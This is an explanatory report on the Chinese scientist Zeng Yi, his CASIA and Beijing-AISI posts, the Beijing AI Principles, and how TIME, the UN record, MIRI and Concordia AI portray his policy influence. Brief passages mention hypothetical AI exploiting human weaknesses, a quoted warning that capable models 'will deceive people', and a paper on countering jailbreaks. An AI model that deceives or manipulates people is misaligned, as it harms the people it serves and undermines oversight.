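# Zeng Yi and CASIA's AI ethics work as seen by Western media and policy analysts

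## Who Zeng Yi is and where CASIA stands in Chinese AI policy

Zeng Yi (Yi Zeng in the Western order) is a Chinese computer scientist who models AI systems on the brain. Since about 2018 he has also worked on the ethics, safety and governance of AI. He spent most of his career at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), a state research institute in Beijing. Foreign journalists and policy analysts often turn to him for a Chinese scientist's view of AI risk, and some treat him as having influence on the Chinese government. His many titles vary widely in importance, so it is hard to judge from them whether he has that influence.

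### From brain models to ethics

Zeng, born in June 1982, joined CASIA in 2012 and rose from assistant researcher to full researcher, a rank equal to professor, according to *曾毅*, his entry in the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. He has led BrainCog since June 2013. BrainCog's *Research Interests*, his own account of his work, describes it as a platform for simulating the brains of different animal species and using the findings to build AI. Much of this research uses spiking neural networks, whose units pass on discrete pulses, as biological neurons do, rather than the continuous values used in ordinary deep networks. His papers include a drone controller modelled on the basal ganglia (the brain region that helps select actions) and two studies of robots that recognise themselves in a mirror. In 2023 his group converted standard image collections into pictures with illusory contours,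 shapes that people see even though no outline is drawn, and found that both old and new deep networks had trouble recognising them.

This work is quite different from the large language models that most AI policy is now about, and it gave Zeng an unusual way into ethics. The long-term aim of BORN, an engine that runs on BrainCog, is "living Artificial General Intelligence" that would join human society as a moral member, and anyone hoping to build that has reason to ask early how people and machines should treat each other. In October 2018 he started Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles, a platform that collects statements of AI principles from companies, institutes and non-profit groups around the world and compares what they have in common and where they differ. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, made him a fellow around the same time, according to *Berggruen Institute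 Announces 2018-2019 Class of Fellows in U.S. and China*.

His recent public statements mix alarm with reassurance. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, he warned that AI could replace humanity and drive it extinct, and that nobody will ever build an AI that is safe in the mathematical sense (观察者网 [Guancha], *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026). Four months later he told the state news site Guangming Online that a model can be made highly safe with no real loss in its ability to solve problems (邢, *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”*, 2026). He credited research that includes his own team's, but the interview gives no figures. He also wanted governments to warn companies of safety hazards promptly, and countries to tell one another about serious incidents. His message in the interview fits the official Chinese line, which pairs development with security, while his warning at the forum is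 much bleaker.

### What CASIA does

CASIA is a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national academy. Its work is mainly technical, and it has no power to make or enforce rules. The academy's *Chinese Researcher on Multimodal Model* (2026) profiles CASIA engineer Wang Jinqiao. In 2021 his team launched Zidongtaichu, a large model that handles text, images and audio, and he also chairs a company that commercialises it.

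CASIA contributes to policy by supplying experts, running joint laboratories and lending its name. It leads the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Superalignment means keeping AI systems in line with human intentions once they are more capable than people. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* also lists CASIA among the eight members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023.

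That gives CASIA a role in Chinese AI policy, but not a central one. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), identifies five Chinese bodies that do the kind of work a foreign safety institute does. They include the Shanghai AI Lab and a national standards committee, but not CASIA.

### Zeng's posts

Zeng's own list of outside appointments, BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, had twenty entries in January 2026, including one academy committee listed twice under different translations. Only three entries have an end date. He may still hold the other posts, or the list may be out of date. Profiles on foreign websites repeat much of it. The posts that matter most for judging his influence fall into three types.

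| Body | Zeng's role | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Research centres** | | |
| International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance | Director | Its team page still named him in August 2026, under CASIA |
| Center for Long-term AI | Founding director | Unclear |
| Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment | Founding director, by April 2025 | Unclear |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Founding dean, by September 2024 | Current |
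| **Chinese advisory bodies** | | |
| National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee | Member since February 2019 | On his own list in January 2026, with no end date |
| AI committee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee | Board member since 2020 | On his own list in January 2026, with no end date |
| **International bodies** | | |
| WHO expert group on AI in health | Expert since 2019 | Unclear; its main guidance came out in June 2021 |
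| UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group on AI ethics | Expert since 2020 | Drafting over; UNESCO adopted the resulting recommendation in 2021 |
| UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI | Member since October 2023 | Work very probably over; final report in September 2024 |

Zeng's main employer appears to have changed during 2026. In January, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), a dialogue between Zeng and a *People's Daily* commentator, still listed him as a researcher at CASIA, as did the English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), in February. By July, 观察者网 was calling him a chair professor at the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University of China, in Beijing, and 邢's November interview used the same title. Neither mentions CASIA, even to say that he has left, so he may well keep a position there. Foreign profiles that describe him only as a CASIA professor, such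 as Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, are out of date or at least incomplete.

The research centres have overlapping members, so several institutional names can refer to one small team. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Team* page lists Enmeng Lu, a CASIA research engineer, as a research fellow and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge as a collaborating fellow. Both are also named in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report that rates how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng led the programme behind it, and Lu belonged to the writing group from Renmin University and Beijing-AISI. Zeng's centre also ran workshops on AI ethics across cultures with Cambridge researchers from 2019 to 2022, which partly explains why English-speaking specialists knew of him early.

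Beijing-AISI is a city-level body, although its short name resembles those of the British and American institutes. The Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University notes that the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it. Beijing-AISI describes its work as monitoring and evaluating risks, developing safeguards and building safer base models. DigiChina found it conspicuously absent from the membership list of CnAISDA, the national network to which CASIA does belong.

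Zeng's most important Chinese advisory post is his seat on the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the governance expert committee), because it advises the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). English-language profiles tend to call him a "board member" of the committee. One example is *Yi Zeng*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), where he is a non-resident senior fellow. Baidu Baike and his own list of posts simply call him a committee member. He also became an invited expert at a MOST research centre on AI development in 2018. Both ties to the ministry are older than the text that made him known abroad.

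### The Beijing AI Principles

That text is the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed non-profit research organisation founded in 2018, issued them. Zeng was the founding director of BAAI's centre for AI ethics and sustainable development, according to Carnegie Council's *Yi Zeng*. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* names him as lead drafter and gives the release date as 25 May; other accounts give 28 May. CASIA's institutional role was smaller than its link with Zeng might suggest. It endorsed the principles on the day of their release, alongside Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computing institute and an industry alliance.

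The document has fifteen principles in three parts. The seven on research and development cover much of what similar documents elsewhere do: AI should respect privacy, dignity and autonomy, developers should consider and try to reduce the harm their products may do, and systems should become fairer, more transparent and easier to audit. One of the seven encourages open platforms so that no company monopolises data. Under the three principles on use, users should know enough about a system to avoid misusing it, and people affected by a system should give informed consent, be able to withdraw their data when something unexpected happens, and have training to help them adapt.

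The five on governance are less standard. They call for caution with applications that could greatly affect employment, and for cooperation across countries and disciplines to avoid a "malicious AI race". They also say that rules should keep pace with the technology without holding back its proper use, and that particular fields should have more detailed guidelines of their own. The last, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research into the potential risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) and superintelligence, which would surpass them. It adds that "strategic designs should be considered" so that AI stays beneficial.

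For 2019, this was an early mention of such risks in a statement with government-backed institutions behind it. It was also mild, because it assigns the research to no one in particular, sets no threshold at which development should stop, and uses the word "considered", which commits no one to anything. The whole document is non-binding. Its preamble calls the principles "an initiative", and they contain no reporting duty, inspection or penalty.

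### Advice and binding rules

MOST's early ethics documents have much the same status. The governance expert committee issued a set of governance principles in June 2019 and a longer code of ethical norms in September 2021, both of which set out what developers should do but carry no penalties. Binding rules have come mainly from another agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which led the regulations on recommendation algorithms (in force from March 2022), synthetic media (January 2023) and generative AI (August 2023). The generative AI regulation requires a company that offers the public a service able to sway opinion to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. *AI Safety in China* (2025), an annual review by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, likewise separates national regulations from science and technology ethics, voluntary standards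 and local government action. The CAC also publishes guidance, so not every CAC text is binding. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) reports that the agency announced a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Zeng's known government seats nearly all concern ethics rather than binding regulation, and Beijing-AISI falls under local government action. His closest tie to the CAC is probably the World Internet Conference, which the agency launched with Zhejiang province in 2014 and whose AI committee he now chairs.

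### Visibility, access and effect

"Influence" can mean at least three things here, and each needs different evidence.

Visibility means that people know of Zeng and seek out his views. The Institute for AI International Governance (2026) at Tsinghua University reported that he spoke at a meeting on existential risk from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026. His place on *TIME*'s list of influential people in AI and his briefing to the UN Security Council are also evidence of visibility. These distinctions show how foreigners and international bodies regard him, and a scientist could have all of them without any contact with Chinese ministers.

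Access means a seat or channel through which Zeng can reach officials. The clearest example is his membership of the governance expert committee. Someone who holds such a seat for years has probably had chances to influence officials, but readers cannot tell from his membership what he argued for in the committee or whether anyone at the ministry took it up.

Zeng has had an effect if a text, a decision or an institution is different because of him. The Beijing AI Principles meet that test because he led the drafting, but they are a research body's statement, and an effect on state policy is harder to establish. In September 2024, *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*, from his International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, urged China to set up safety laboratories and evaluation centres and to build a network for cooperation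 on AI safety. CnAISDA, a network of roughly that kind, appeared the following February. The timing is equally consistent with Zeng's centre having helped bring it about and with many people in Beijing having wanted such a network that year, though the absence of his own institute from the membership list counts against the first explanation. Choosing between them would require an early draft with his wording in it or an official's account of where the proposal came from.

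## Press profiles, interviews and the TIME100 AI list

### The first stories, in 2019

The Beijing AI Principles drew foreign press attention to Zeng's work, although the early stories were more about the Chinese government than about him. MIT Technology Review published *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* on 31 May 2019, within a week of the release. The article suggested that the new code might signal a willingness in Beijing to rethink how it uses AI. It called the text "remarkably similar" to Western frameworks, and said the passages on privacy and freedom showed that Chinese policy circles were surprisingly ready to discuss such things. The opening paragraphs name BAAI and its backers, MOST and the Beijing city government, but not Zeng, and refer to the authors only as "Chinese scientists and engineers". Zeng's own centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics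 and Governance, still includes the article in its *Media Coverage*.

A reader commenting on *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int’l cooperation*, a forum post with a similar headline, objected that "Beijing" there meant a group of institutes and companies that mostly happen to be in the city. The reader was right about who issued and endorsed the BAAI principles, but because MOST backed BAAI, they are better evidence of the government's views than the comment implies. The magazine's guess about willingness to talk held up quickly, since MOST's own expert committee issued its governance principles the following month. However, principles without penalties are little evidence of whether the government changed how it uses AI.

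TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology, gave Zeng more credit in its 2019 commentary *Beijing AI Principles*. It called him "one of the key authors" and referred readers to his Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles project for a full list of such statements. TechNode also said that many Chinese researchers knew the English-language statements on AI ethics, while few people outside China had heard of Tencent's or Baidu's. That imbalance makes a scientist who writes in English and collects such statements much more likely to be noticed abroad than his colleagues, though not necessarily by officials at home.

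### What TIME reported in 2023

Zeng became much better known in 2023, when AI extinction risk became front-page news. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reports that more than 370 experts and executives signed, only three of them Chinese: Zeng, and Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University. Western editors therefore had few Chinese scientists to choose from if they wanted one who worried publicly about extinction. Seven weeks later Zeng briefed the UN Security Council, and on 7 September *TIME* included him in its first TIME100 AI, a list of the hundred most influential people in the field.

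Will Henshall wrote *TIME*'s entry on Zeng. BestHub's *Who Are the 100 Most Influential AI Leaders of 2023?* places him among the "thinkers", with Geoffrey Hinton, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun; *TIME*'s other categories were leaders, innovators and shapers. *These are the five most influential people in AI in Asia* (2023), a selection from the list by the trade magazine Business Chief, credits Zeng with brain-inspired AI research, an "instrumental" part in the Beijing AI Principles and help in developing UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. It also repeats his statement to *TIME* that he was "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees".

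Zeng's known posts support part of that sentence, since he sat on two national committees and the plural is therefore accurate. "Highly" is his own assessment, and "policymaking" could mean anything from drafting a regulation to commenting on a non-binding code. By contrast, Business Chief wrote in its entry on Robin Li, the head of Baidu, that the industry ministry had recently enlisted him to lead a task force that would draw up a standard for large language models. A reporter could check that later by looking for the standard, whereas Zeng named no document to look for.

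### How TIME chose its names

*How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (Jacobs, 2023) describes how editors and reporters spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources, cut several hundred nominations down to a hundred, and interviewed nearly everyone they chose. The youngest person chosen was Sneha Revanur, an 18-year-old campaigner. They wanted industry leaders, people outside the companies grappling with ethical questions, and innovators using AI on social problems. Someone could qualify in any of these categories without having changed a government's policy.

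A listing is fair evidence that people *TIME*'s reporters trust thought Zeng worth including. It doesn't show much about his standing with Chinese ministries, because selection depends on whom an American magazine's sources know, and those sources probably didn't include the Beijing officials who deal with the governance expert committee. Reporters who interview the nominees learn more about their views than about their importance.

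*TIME* had firmer grounds for including some Chinese figures on later lists. TIME's *Zhuang Rongwen* (2024) profiles the director of the CAC and bases the case for him on his agency's actions. By then the government had approved more than 40 Chinese language models under the agency's generative AI rules, and in 2022 the agency had fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion. The legal scholar in TIME's *Zhang Linghan* has no such power, but she is listed as an author of draft legislation, has taken part in legislative consultations, and holds expert seats at the industry and public security ministries. TIME's *Zhou Bowen* (2026) profiles the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who chairs a working group on frontier AI risks at TC260, the national cybersecurity standards body. The group was formed only in March 2026, so the "central role" *TIME* gives him is partly a forecast.

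Andrew Yao, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner, is a closer match to Zeng. TIME (2024) introduced him as a prominent scientist who had called for an international regulatory body for AI. That is a reason to listen to him, but it does not show whether the Chinese government does. On this evidence, Zhuang has power, Zhang has worked on legal texts, and Zhou holds a post in which he may produce standards. The evidence in Zeng's 2023 entry is the Beijing AI Principles and his own account of his committee work.

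Zeng's absence from any later list is weak evidence about his standing. For 2024 the editors set out to find "the best new additions", and 91 of the hundred names were new, so at most nine people from the 2023 list returned.

### The Security Council briefing

The event that later writers cite most readily is the Security Council briefing of 18 July 2023, the Council's first formal meeting on AI. Britain held the presidency that month and made the meeting one of its signature events, as Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explained beforehand. The outside experts were Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic.

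The verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) shows that much of Zeng's speech concerned ordinary AI. He called current systems, including generative AI, information-processing tools with no real understanding, and said they therefore cannot act as responsible agents in human decisions. He said AI should not make life-and-death decisions or conduct negotiations between countries, where it might amplify deception and distrust. He also said a chatbot should not write "I think", because there is no "I" in it. He wanted human control of every AI-enabled weapon, and added that the human in charge must not be so overloaded with information that the control is only nominal.

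He then argued that AI could cause human extinction in the near term as well as the long term. In his view, the near-term danger doesn't depend on great intelligence. People have not found a way to protect themselves from an AI that exploits human weaknesses, and such a system would not even know what "humans, death and life" mean. This is consistent with his low opinion of current AI, because he sees its lack of understanding as part of the danger. The long-term danger is superintelligence, because "we have not given super-intelligence any practical reasons why it should protect humankind". He thought a solution might take decades and might require people to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. Presumably he meant that a superior intelligence could learn from how people treat weaker creatures, but he did not say so.

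Zeng said that humans should always make the final decision on the use of nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. He asked the Council to consider a working group on AI for peace and security, in which experts could reach agreement more easily than diplomats. Brazil's delegate, without mentioning this proposal, argued that the General Assembly was the better place for long-term discussion of AI. Switzerland's delegate quoted Zeng's line that AI should "never, ever pretend to be human" in support of her own call for human-centred AI.

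Most news reports gave Zeng little space. Reuters introduced him as co-director of the China-UK Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, leaving out CASIA, the affiliation in the UN's own record, and then quoted Secretary-General António Guterres. Global News in Canada ran the Reuters copy. The South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become runaway horse*, which takes its headline from the Chinese ambassador's speech, has the same sentence about the briefers. The Philippine News Agency's *UN holds first-ever talks on artificial intelligence* reported some of what Zeng said, under the heading "Human control", and the United Nations press summary included both his doubts about current AI and his extinction warning.

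The extinction warning is the part of Zeng's briefing that people remembered. Within three days, *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* (Glenn, 2023) had reduced the briefing to a call for near-term and long-term strategies against extinction from superintelligence, leaving out his separate point about ordinary AI.

### From personal view to "signal from China"

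Three years later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cited the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026). MIRI is a Californian organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Its memo collects statements by "the Chinese government and prominent figures" to show a desire to coordinate on AI risk, and lists Zeng's words alongside those of President Xi Jinping, Premier Li Qiang and the foreign ministry.

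MIRI took its quotation from *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper that printed the speech the next day, and the wording differs from the UN record. In the newspaper's version, Zeng speaks of "the risk of AI replacing and causing the extinction of humankind"; the UN version doesn't include "replacing". This difference matters little because the meaning is similar. MIRI's cut matters slightly more because it removes his reason for the near-term risk and leaves only the prediction.

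The larger difficulty with treating Zeng's speech as Chinese policy is that he told the Council he was giving "my personal view". The British president had invited both Zeng and Clark under rule 39 of the Council's procedure, which covers individuals with relevant expertise, and nobody takes Clark's speech as a statement of American policy. Ambassador Zhang Jun spoke for China at the same meeting. Zhang wanted safeguards to keep AI from running away "like a wild horse", and insisted that humans keep the ability to press a pause button. He also complained about developed countries that obstruct others' technology, and defended each country's right to govern AI in line with its own conditions. He did not mention extinction, superintelligence or nuclear weapons. Zeng proposed a working group, but Zhang suggested only that the Council could study the effects of AI in conflicts.

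MIRI's reading still has some merit. Zeng worked for a state institute, and *Global Times* was unlikely to have printed a speech that the authorities found unacceptable. The speech therefore shows that a Chinese scientist could warn of extinction in a very public setting with no sign of official displeasure, which was useful for foreigners to learn in 2023. It doesn't show that the government agreed with him. Zhang thanked Zeng for his insights, but he thanked Clark at the same time.

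MIRI's other quotations, including Zhang's own speech and Xi's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control", are much better evidence of the state's position. Xi's phrase is closer to Zeng's concerns than anything Zhang said about AI in 2023, but that doesn't show that Zeng influenced it. Yao and others in China had been giving similar warnings, as had many people abroad, and nothing in the memo connects the phrase to any one of them.

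MIRI also lists Zeng among the leaders of CnAISDA, citing a Carnegie Endowment paper, and dates the network's founding to June 2025, when that paper came out, rather than to February. Beijing-AISI is not on the network's membership list, which is a reason for caution about how large a part Zeng plays in it. The memo also quotes a warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", from a *South China Morning Post* article of 24 June 2025, which is easy to misattribute but comes from Yao.

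### His views in interviews since 2024

Zeng's demands have become stricter since 2023, although his view of the risks has changed little. In June 2023, *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (Zeng, 2023) called for thorough research, "extreme and stress testing" and a Global AI Safety Committee open to all countries. These measures assume that development continues. He had also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. A year later, in an interview with Concordia AI that MIRI quotes, he said a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. He attributed to "many people" the further idea that it would compete with humans for resources.

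By 2026 Zeng was arguing for a stop to the development of superintelligence. An open letter calling for a "prohibition" on superintelligence prompted his interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, and China Daily ran excerpts in English under the headline "Better slow than sorry". Its editor's note presents safety as the top priority, then adds that the views "don't necessarily represent those of China Daily". Newspapers everywhere print such disclaimers, so this one is no sign of official disapproval, but it does mean that publication in a state newspaper is not an endorsement.

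He explained the position to an American audience in April 2026, at the panel that Senator Bernie Sanders convened. The other speakers were Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. The panel discussed whether Hinton exaggerates in putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, and whether Yao exaggerates in speaking of existential risks. Zeng sides with the warnings in the transcript by Pekingnology, a newsletter on China. He says he backed the statement on superintelligence, along with Tegmark and Xue, because there is so far no scientific evidence that such a system can be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical way to do it.

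"So far" makes the stop conditional, so development could resume once someone produced the evidence. The stop is permanent if he wants mathematical proof, which he ruled out at the World Peace Forum in July, but it might be temporary if he would accept good engineering evidence. His cheerful remarks in November about making models safe without really reducing their abilities fit either reading, if he meant today's models.

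Interviews like these may matter more inside China than abroad. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that such statements, whatever the reasons for them, have mainly affected Chinese public opinion. These scientists are among the most prominent and authoritative domestic voices that lay people with a moderate interest in AI will have heard, and the party-state then has to work with the opinions that result. Zeng could plausibly gain influence this way without a committee seat, and his appearances in *People's Daily* and on Guangming Online would then matter more than his place on TIME's list. Showing that this has happened would take survey data, and even then his contribution would be hard to separate from Yao's or Hinton's.

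The press has recorded many of Zeng's own statements, which are the best evidence of what he believes. They are much weaker evidence of his role in making policy, because he has a stake in how that role is described and the committees work out of public view. The strongest claim about his role in this coverage, the phrase "highly involved" in the *TIME* profile, comes from Zeng himself.

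## What translations and monitoring reports record

There is evidence from a source other than Zeng for at least his seat on the governance expert committee. On 17 June 2019, the day the committee issued its principles for "responsible AI", the Washington think tank New America published an English version with a list of the members. DigiChina, a project on Chinese technology policy that has since moved to Stanford University, produced New America's *Translation* (2019).

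### The committee and its text

The committee had seven members. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired it, and Zeng sat with professors from three other universities and representatives of the online retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition company Megvii. In a group that small, he very probably had some say in the text. He also helped present the principles. In China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles*, which draws on the state news agency Xinhua, Xue explains their purpose and Zeng points to their emphasis on international cooperation.

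Readers can easily miss the list of members now. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the copy on the Stanford site, includes the principles but omits the members and the introduction. The official English text, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is credited to the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence. Without the word "expert", that name makes the committee sound like a governing body. Xue described its job more modestly, as researching policy recommendations and finding areas for international cooperation.

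New America's introduction discusses the text alongside the Beijing AI Principles, which BAAI had released three weeks earlier. The two have much in common.

| Subject | Beijing AI Principles (May 2019) | National governance principles (June 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | "Optimising symbiosis" | "Human-machine harmony" |
| Control | Developers try to reduce harm; systems become more transparent and easier to audit | An article on "secure/safe and controllable" AI adds resistance to tampering and a capacity for security assessment |
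| Personal data | People can withdraw their data when something unexpected happens | Better mechanisms for authorising and revoking the use of data |
| Monopolies | Open platforms, so that no company monopolises data | Avoid data and platform monopolies |
| Long-term risk | Continuous research into the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence | Continued research into risks from "increasingly advanced AI" |

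Some of these matches are weak evidence of influence. Most statements on AI ethics include transparency, and "harmony" had been a slogan of Chinese officials since the 2000s, so the committee could have chosen it without Zeng. The passages on revoking data and on monopolies are more specific, and suggest that the people who drafted the second text knew the first, or that both groups drew on the same material.

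The passage on long-term risk is the most interesting because it is closest to Zeng's own concerns. It comes at the end of both documents and recommends much the same thing in each, more research into future risks so that AI stays beneficial. But the national text mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor superintelligence. If Zeng proposed the sentence, his colleagues or the ministry removed the terms that matter most to him, and his influence was real but diluted. A committee writing about AI governance in 2019 could also have added a sentence on future risks without his prompting.

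The timing makes it even harder to tell who influenced whom. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, said in May that the committee was already drafting its principles, so the two groups were probably working at the same time and either could have influenced the other. Zeng was also not the only possible link between them. MOST backed both BAAI and the committee, and another committee member, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, was BAAI's dean by 2023. An outsider, the investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee, also reportedly sent written recommendations to the committee's first meeting. The roster is good evidence that Zeng had access, but showing that he changed the national text would require dated drafts or a record of who proposed what.

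### Two early readings of the Beijing AI Principles

Danit Gal, then an adviser to a UN panel on digital cooperation, discussed both texts in an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta. Gal found the national principles considerably similar to two earlier Chinese documents, the BAAI text and a draft industry pledge from May 2019. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology backed the pledge, and its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), drafted it. Zeng had no known part in the pledge. If the national text resembles it as well, much of the resemblance may come from ideas that were common in Beijing that spring, when the heads of Baidu and Tencent were also asking for AI ethics rules.

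Gal found the BAAI text distinctive for its practical detail, its attention to the long term and the phrase "optimising symbiosis". Zeng explained the phrase as the Chinese philosophical principle of harmony, in which all forms of life evolve together rather than in competition. He thought it especially relevant to relations between people and machines. This fits his plan for a "living" AI that joins human society, so the phrase may well be his own contribution. Gal saw a related idea in the national principles' "human-machine harmony" and called that vision unique. Gal may be a sympathetic reader, since Zeng's research centre lists Gal as a collaborating fellow, though the fellowship may have begun after the essay came out.

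TechNode was more sceptical, though it thought BAAI's statement was better than the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had released days before. The OECD text had five principles and five suggestions to governments, each a single sentence. BAAI's was more specific and acknowledged long-term risks. TechNode also guessed, reasonably, that MOST had "very likely" approved the statement, which would make it a step towards an official position.

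TechNode objected to what the Chinese state was doing with AI. It pointed to mass surveillance of people of certain ethnicities, and to a 2018 paper, with funding from the national science foundation, on models that identify a person's ethnicity. It therefore found the principles hard to take seriously, but believed that the people who wrote them probably did so in good faith. Both judgements can be right, since the writers had no control over the police.

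### Concordia AI's count of safety research

Concordia AI has followed Chinese AI safety in English since 2023, in a newsletter and a series of long reports called *State of AI Safety in China*. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, the first report came out on 23 October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. It surveyed regulation, diplomacy, technical research, expert opinion, company practice and public opinion, and counted at least thirteen notable laboratories with recent safety research. Zeng had signed both of that year's open letters on AI risk, and the report cited the Chinese experts who signed them as a sign that worry about advanced AI had become mainstream.

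The second edition, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), uses a more exact method in the technical part. Its researchers collected papers on frontier AI safety from April 2023 to May 2024 that had substantial Chinese authorship. They defined frontier AI as large general-purpose models and specialised systems that could be dangerous, such as those for designing biological agents. The researchers then looked at each paper's last two or three authors, who usually direct the work. They counted a group as "key" if at least one of its researchers appeared in one of those positions on three or more papers.

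Eleven groups passed. The report's text names ten, including groups at Tsinghua, Peking University, Fudan, the Shanghai AI Lab, Microsoft Research Asia and ByteDance. None of the ten is at CASIA, and the eleventh is very unlikely to be, since the text never mentions CASIA or Zeng.

This result is less damaging than it looks. Concordia excluded safety papers on smaller models and warned that this removed many relevant papers. Zeng's work on spiking neural networks would not have counted, however good it was. The rule was also much stricter than in 2023, and five of the original thirteen groups fell off the list.

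The counting rule does not explain Zeng's absence from the chapters on policy, expert opinion and international work. Those chapters name several people with well-documented access to policymakers. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who briefed President Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, had warned of human extinction in newspapers run by the Central Party School and the party's publicity department. Zhang Linghan had led an expert draft of a national AI law, which officials from the legislature, the CAC, the foreign ministry and MOST discussed at a meeting. Concordia introduced her as a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, to which Zeng also belonged. The edition concentrates on about seven months, and Zeng may have done little in that time that interested its authors, but they evidently felt able to describe Chinese AI safety policy without him.

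Concordia AI reported in its review of 2024 that the number of key groups rose from 11 in May to 24 in December. A group needed more than one paper to be counted. By December, Zeng's organisations had started to publish in the field. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* lists *Jailbreak Antidote*, an October 2024 paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing-AISI and the Center for Long-term AI. *Jailbreak Antidote* describes a way to adjust the balance between a language model's safety and usefulness while the model is running, by changing a small part of its internal representations.

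Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* often credits papers to the Chinese Academy of Sciences without specifying which of its many institutes was involved, so counting all of them as CASIA's would exaggerate its part. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), for example, credits the academy and the company Xiaohongshu with a method for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Humans judge critiques of the system's answers, or critiques of those critiques, instead of the answers themselves. The researchers found this easier for people, though current models were poor at criticising their own work. The method is relevant to superalignment, but the newsletter's attribution does not connect it to Zeng or CASIA.

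The 2026 edition of the series came out on 14 July, with an interactive companion website.

### Zeng in the newsletter

Concordia AI's newsletter has given Zeng more attention. *AI Safety in China #1*, from 2023, called him "a leading academic advisor to the Chinese government" because he was one of the seven experts on the governance expert committee. "Advisor" is accurate, but membership alone doesn't prove he was a leading one, since all seven experts were members. The same issue is careful about whom he represents, and its reading is better than MIRI's three years later. It took the Chinese ambassador's speech to the UN Security Council as a sign of government concern, and Zeng's as a sign of worry "within elite Chinese circles".

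When several bureaus of the Beijing city government set up Beijing-AISI in September 2024, the newsletter reported that Zeng's deputy there is Wei Kai, who runs CAICT's AI research institute. Most profiles of Zeng leave this out. CAICT has a central part in setting AI standards, testing models and organising companies' safety commitments, so Wei gives Zeng a working contact with an organisation that ministries use. That contact is probably more useful to Zeng than several of his listed titles.

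CAICT has not adopted Zeng's priorities. In a 58-page report on AI safety published in November 2025, it rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence a "medium-low" priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT accepted that loss of control would cause very severe harm but considered it unlikely in the near term. Two years earlier, Zeng had told the UN Security Council that extinction was a near-term risk as well as a long-term one.

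Zeng gave his own view the same month at the World Internet Conference, in a report he led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The report, which came a year before the one that rated countries' readiness, had contributions from around 40 Chinese and foreign experts. It warned of threats to international security "and even human survival". It noted that only a few countries take part in cross-border safety tests of the most advanced models, and proposed a broader system centred on the UN. Countries would agree on which uncontrollable risks threaten humanity and jointly restrict AI in areas such as missiles and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They would also share testing tools to get early warning, and have emergency procedures for suspending a risky experiment or halting a model's deployment.

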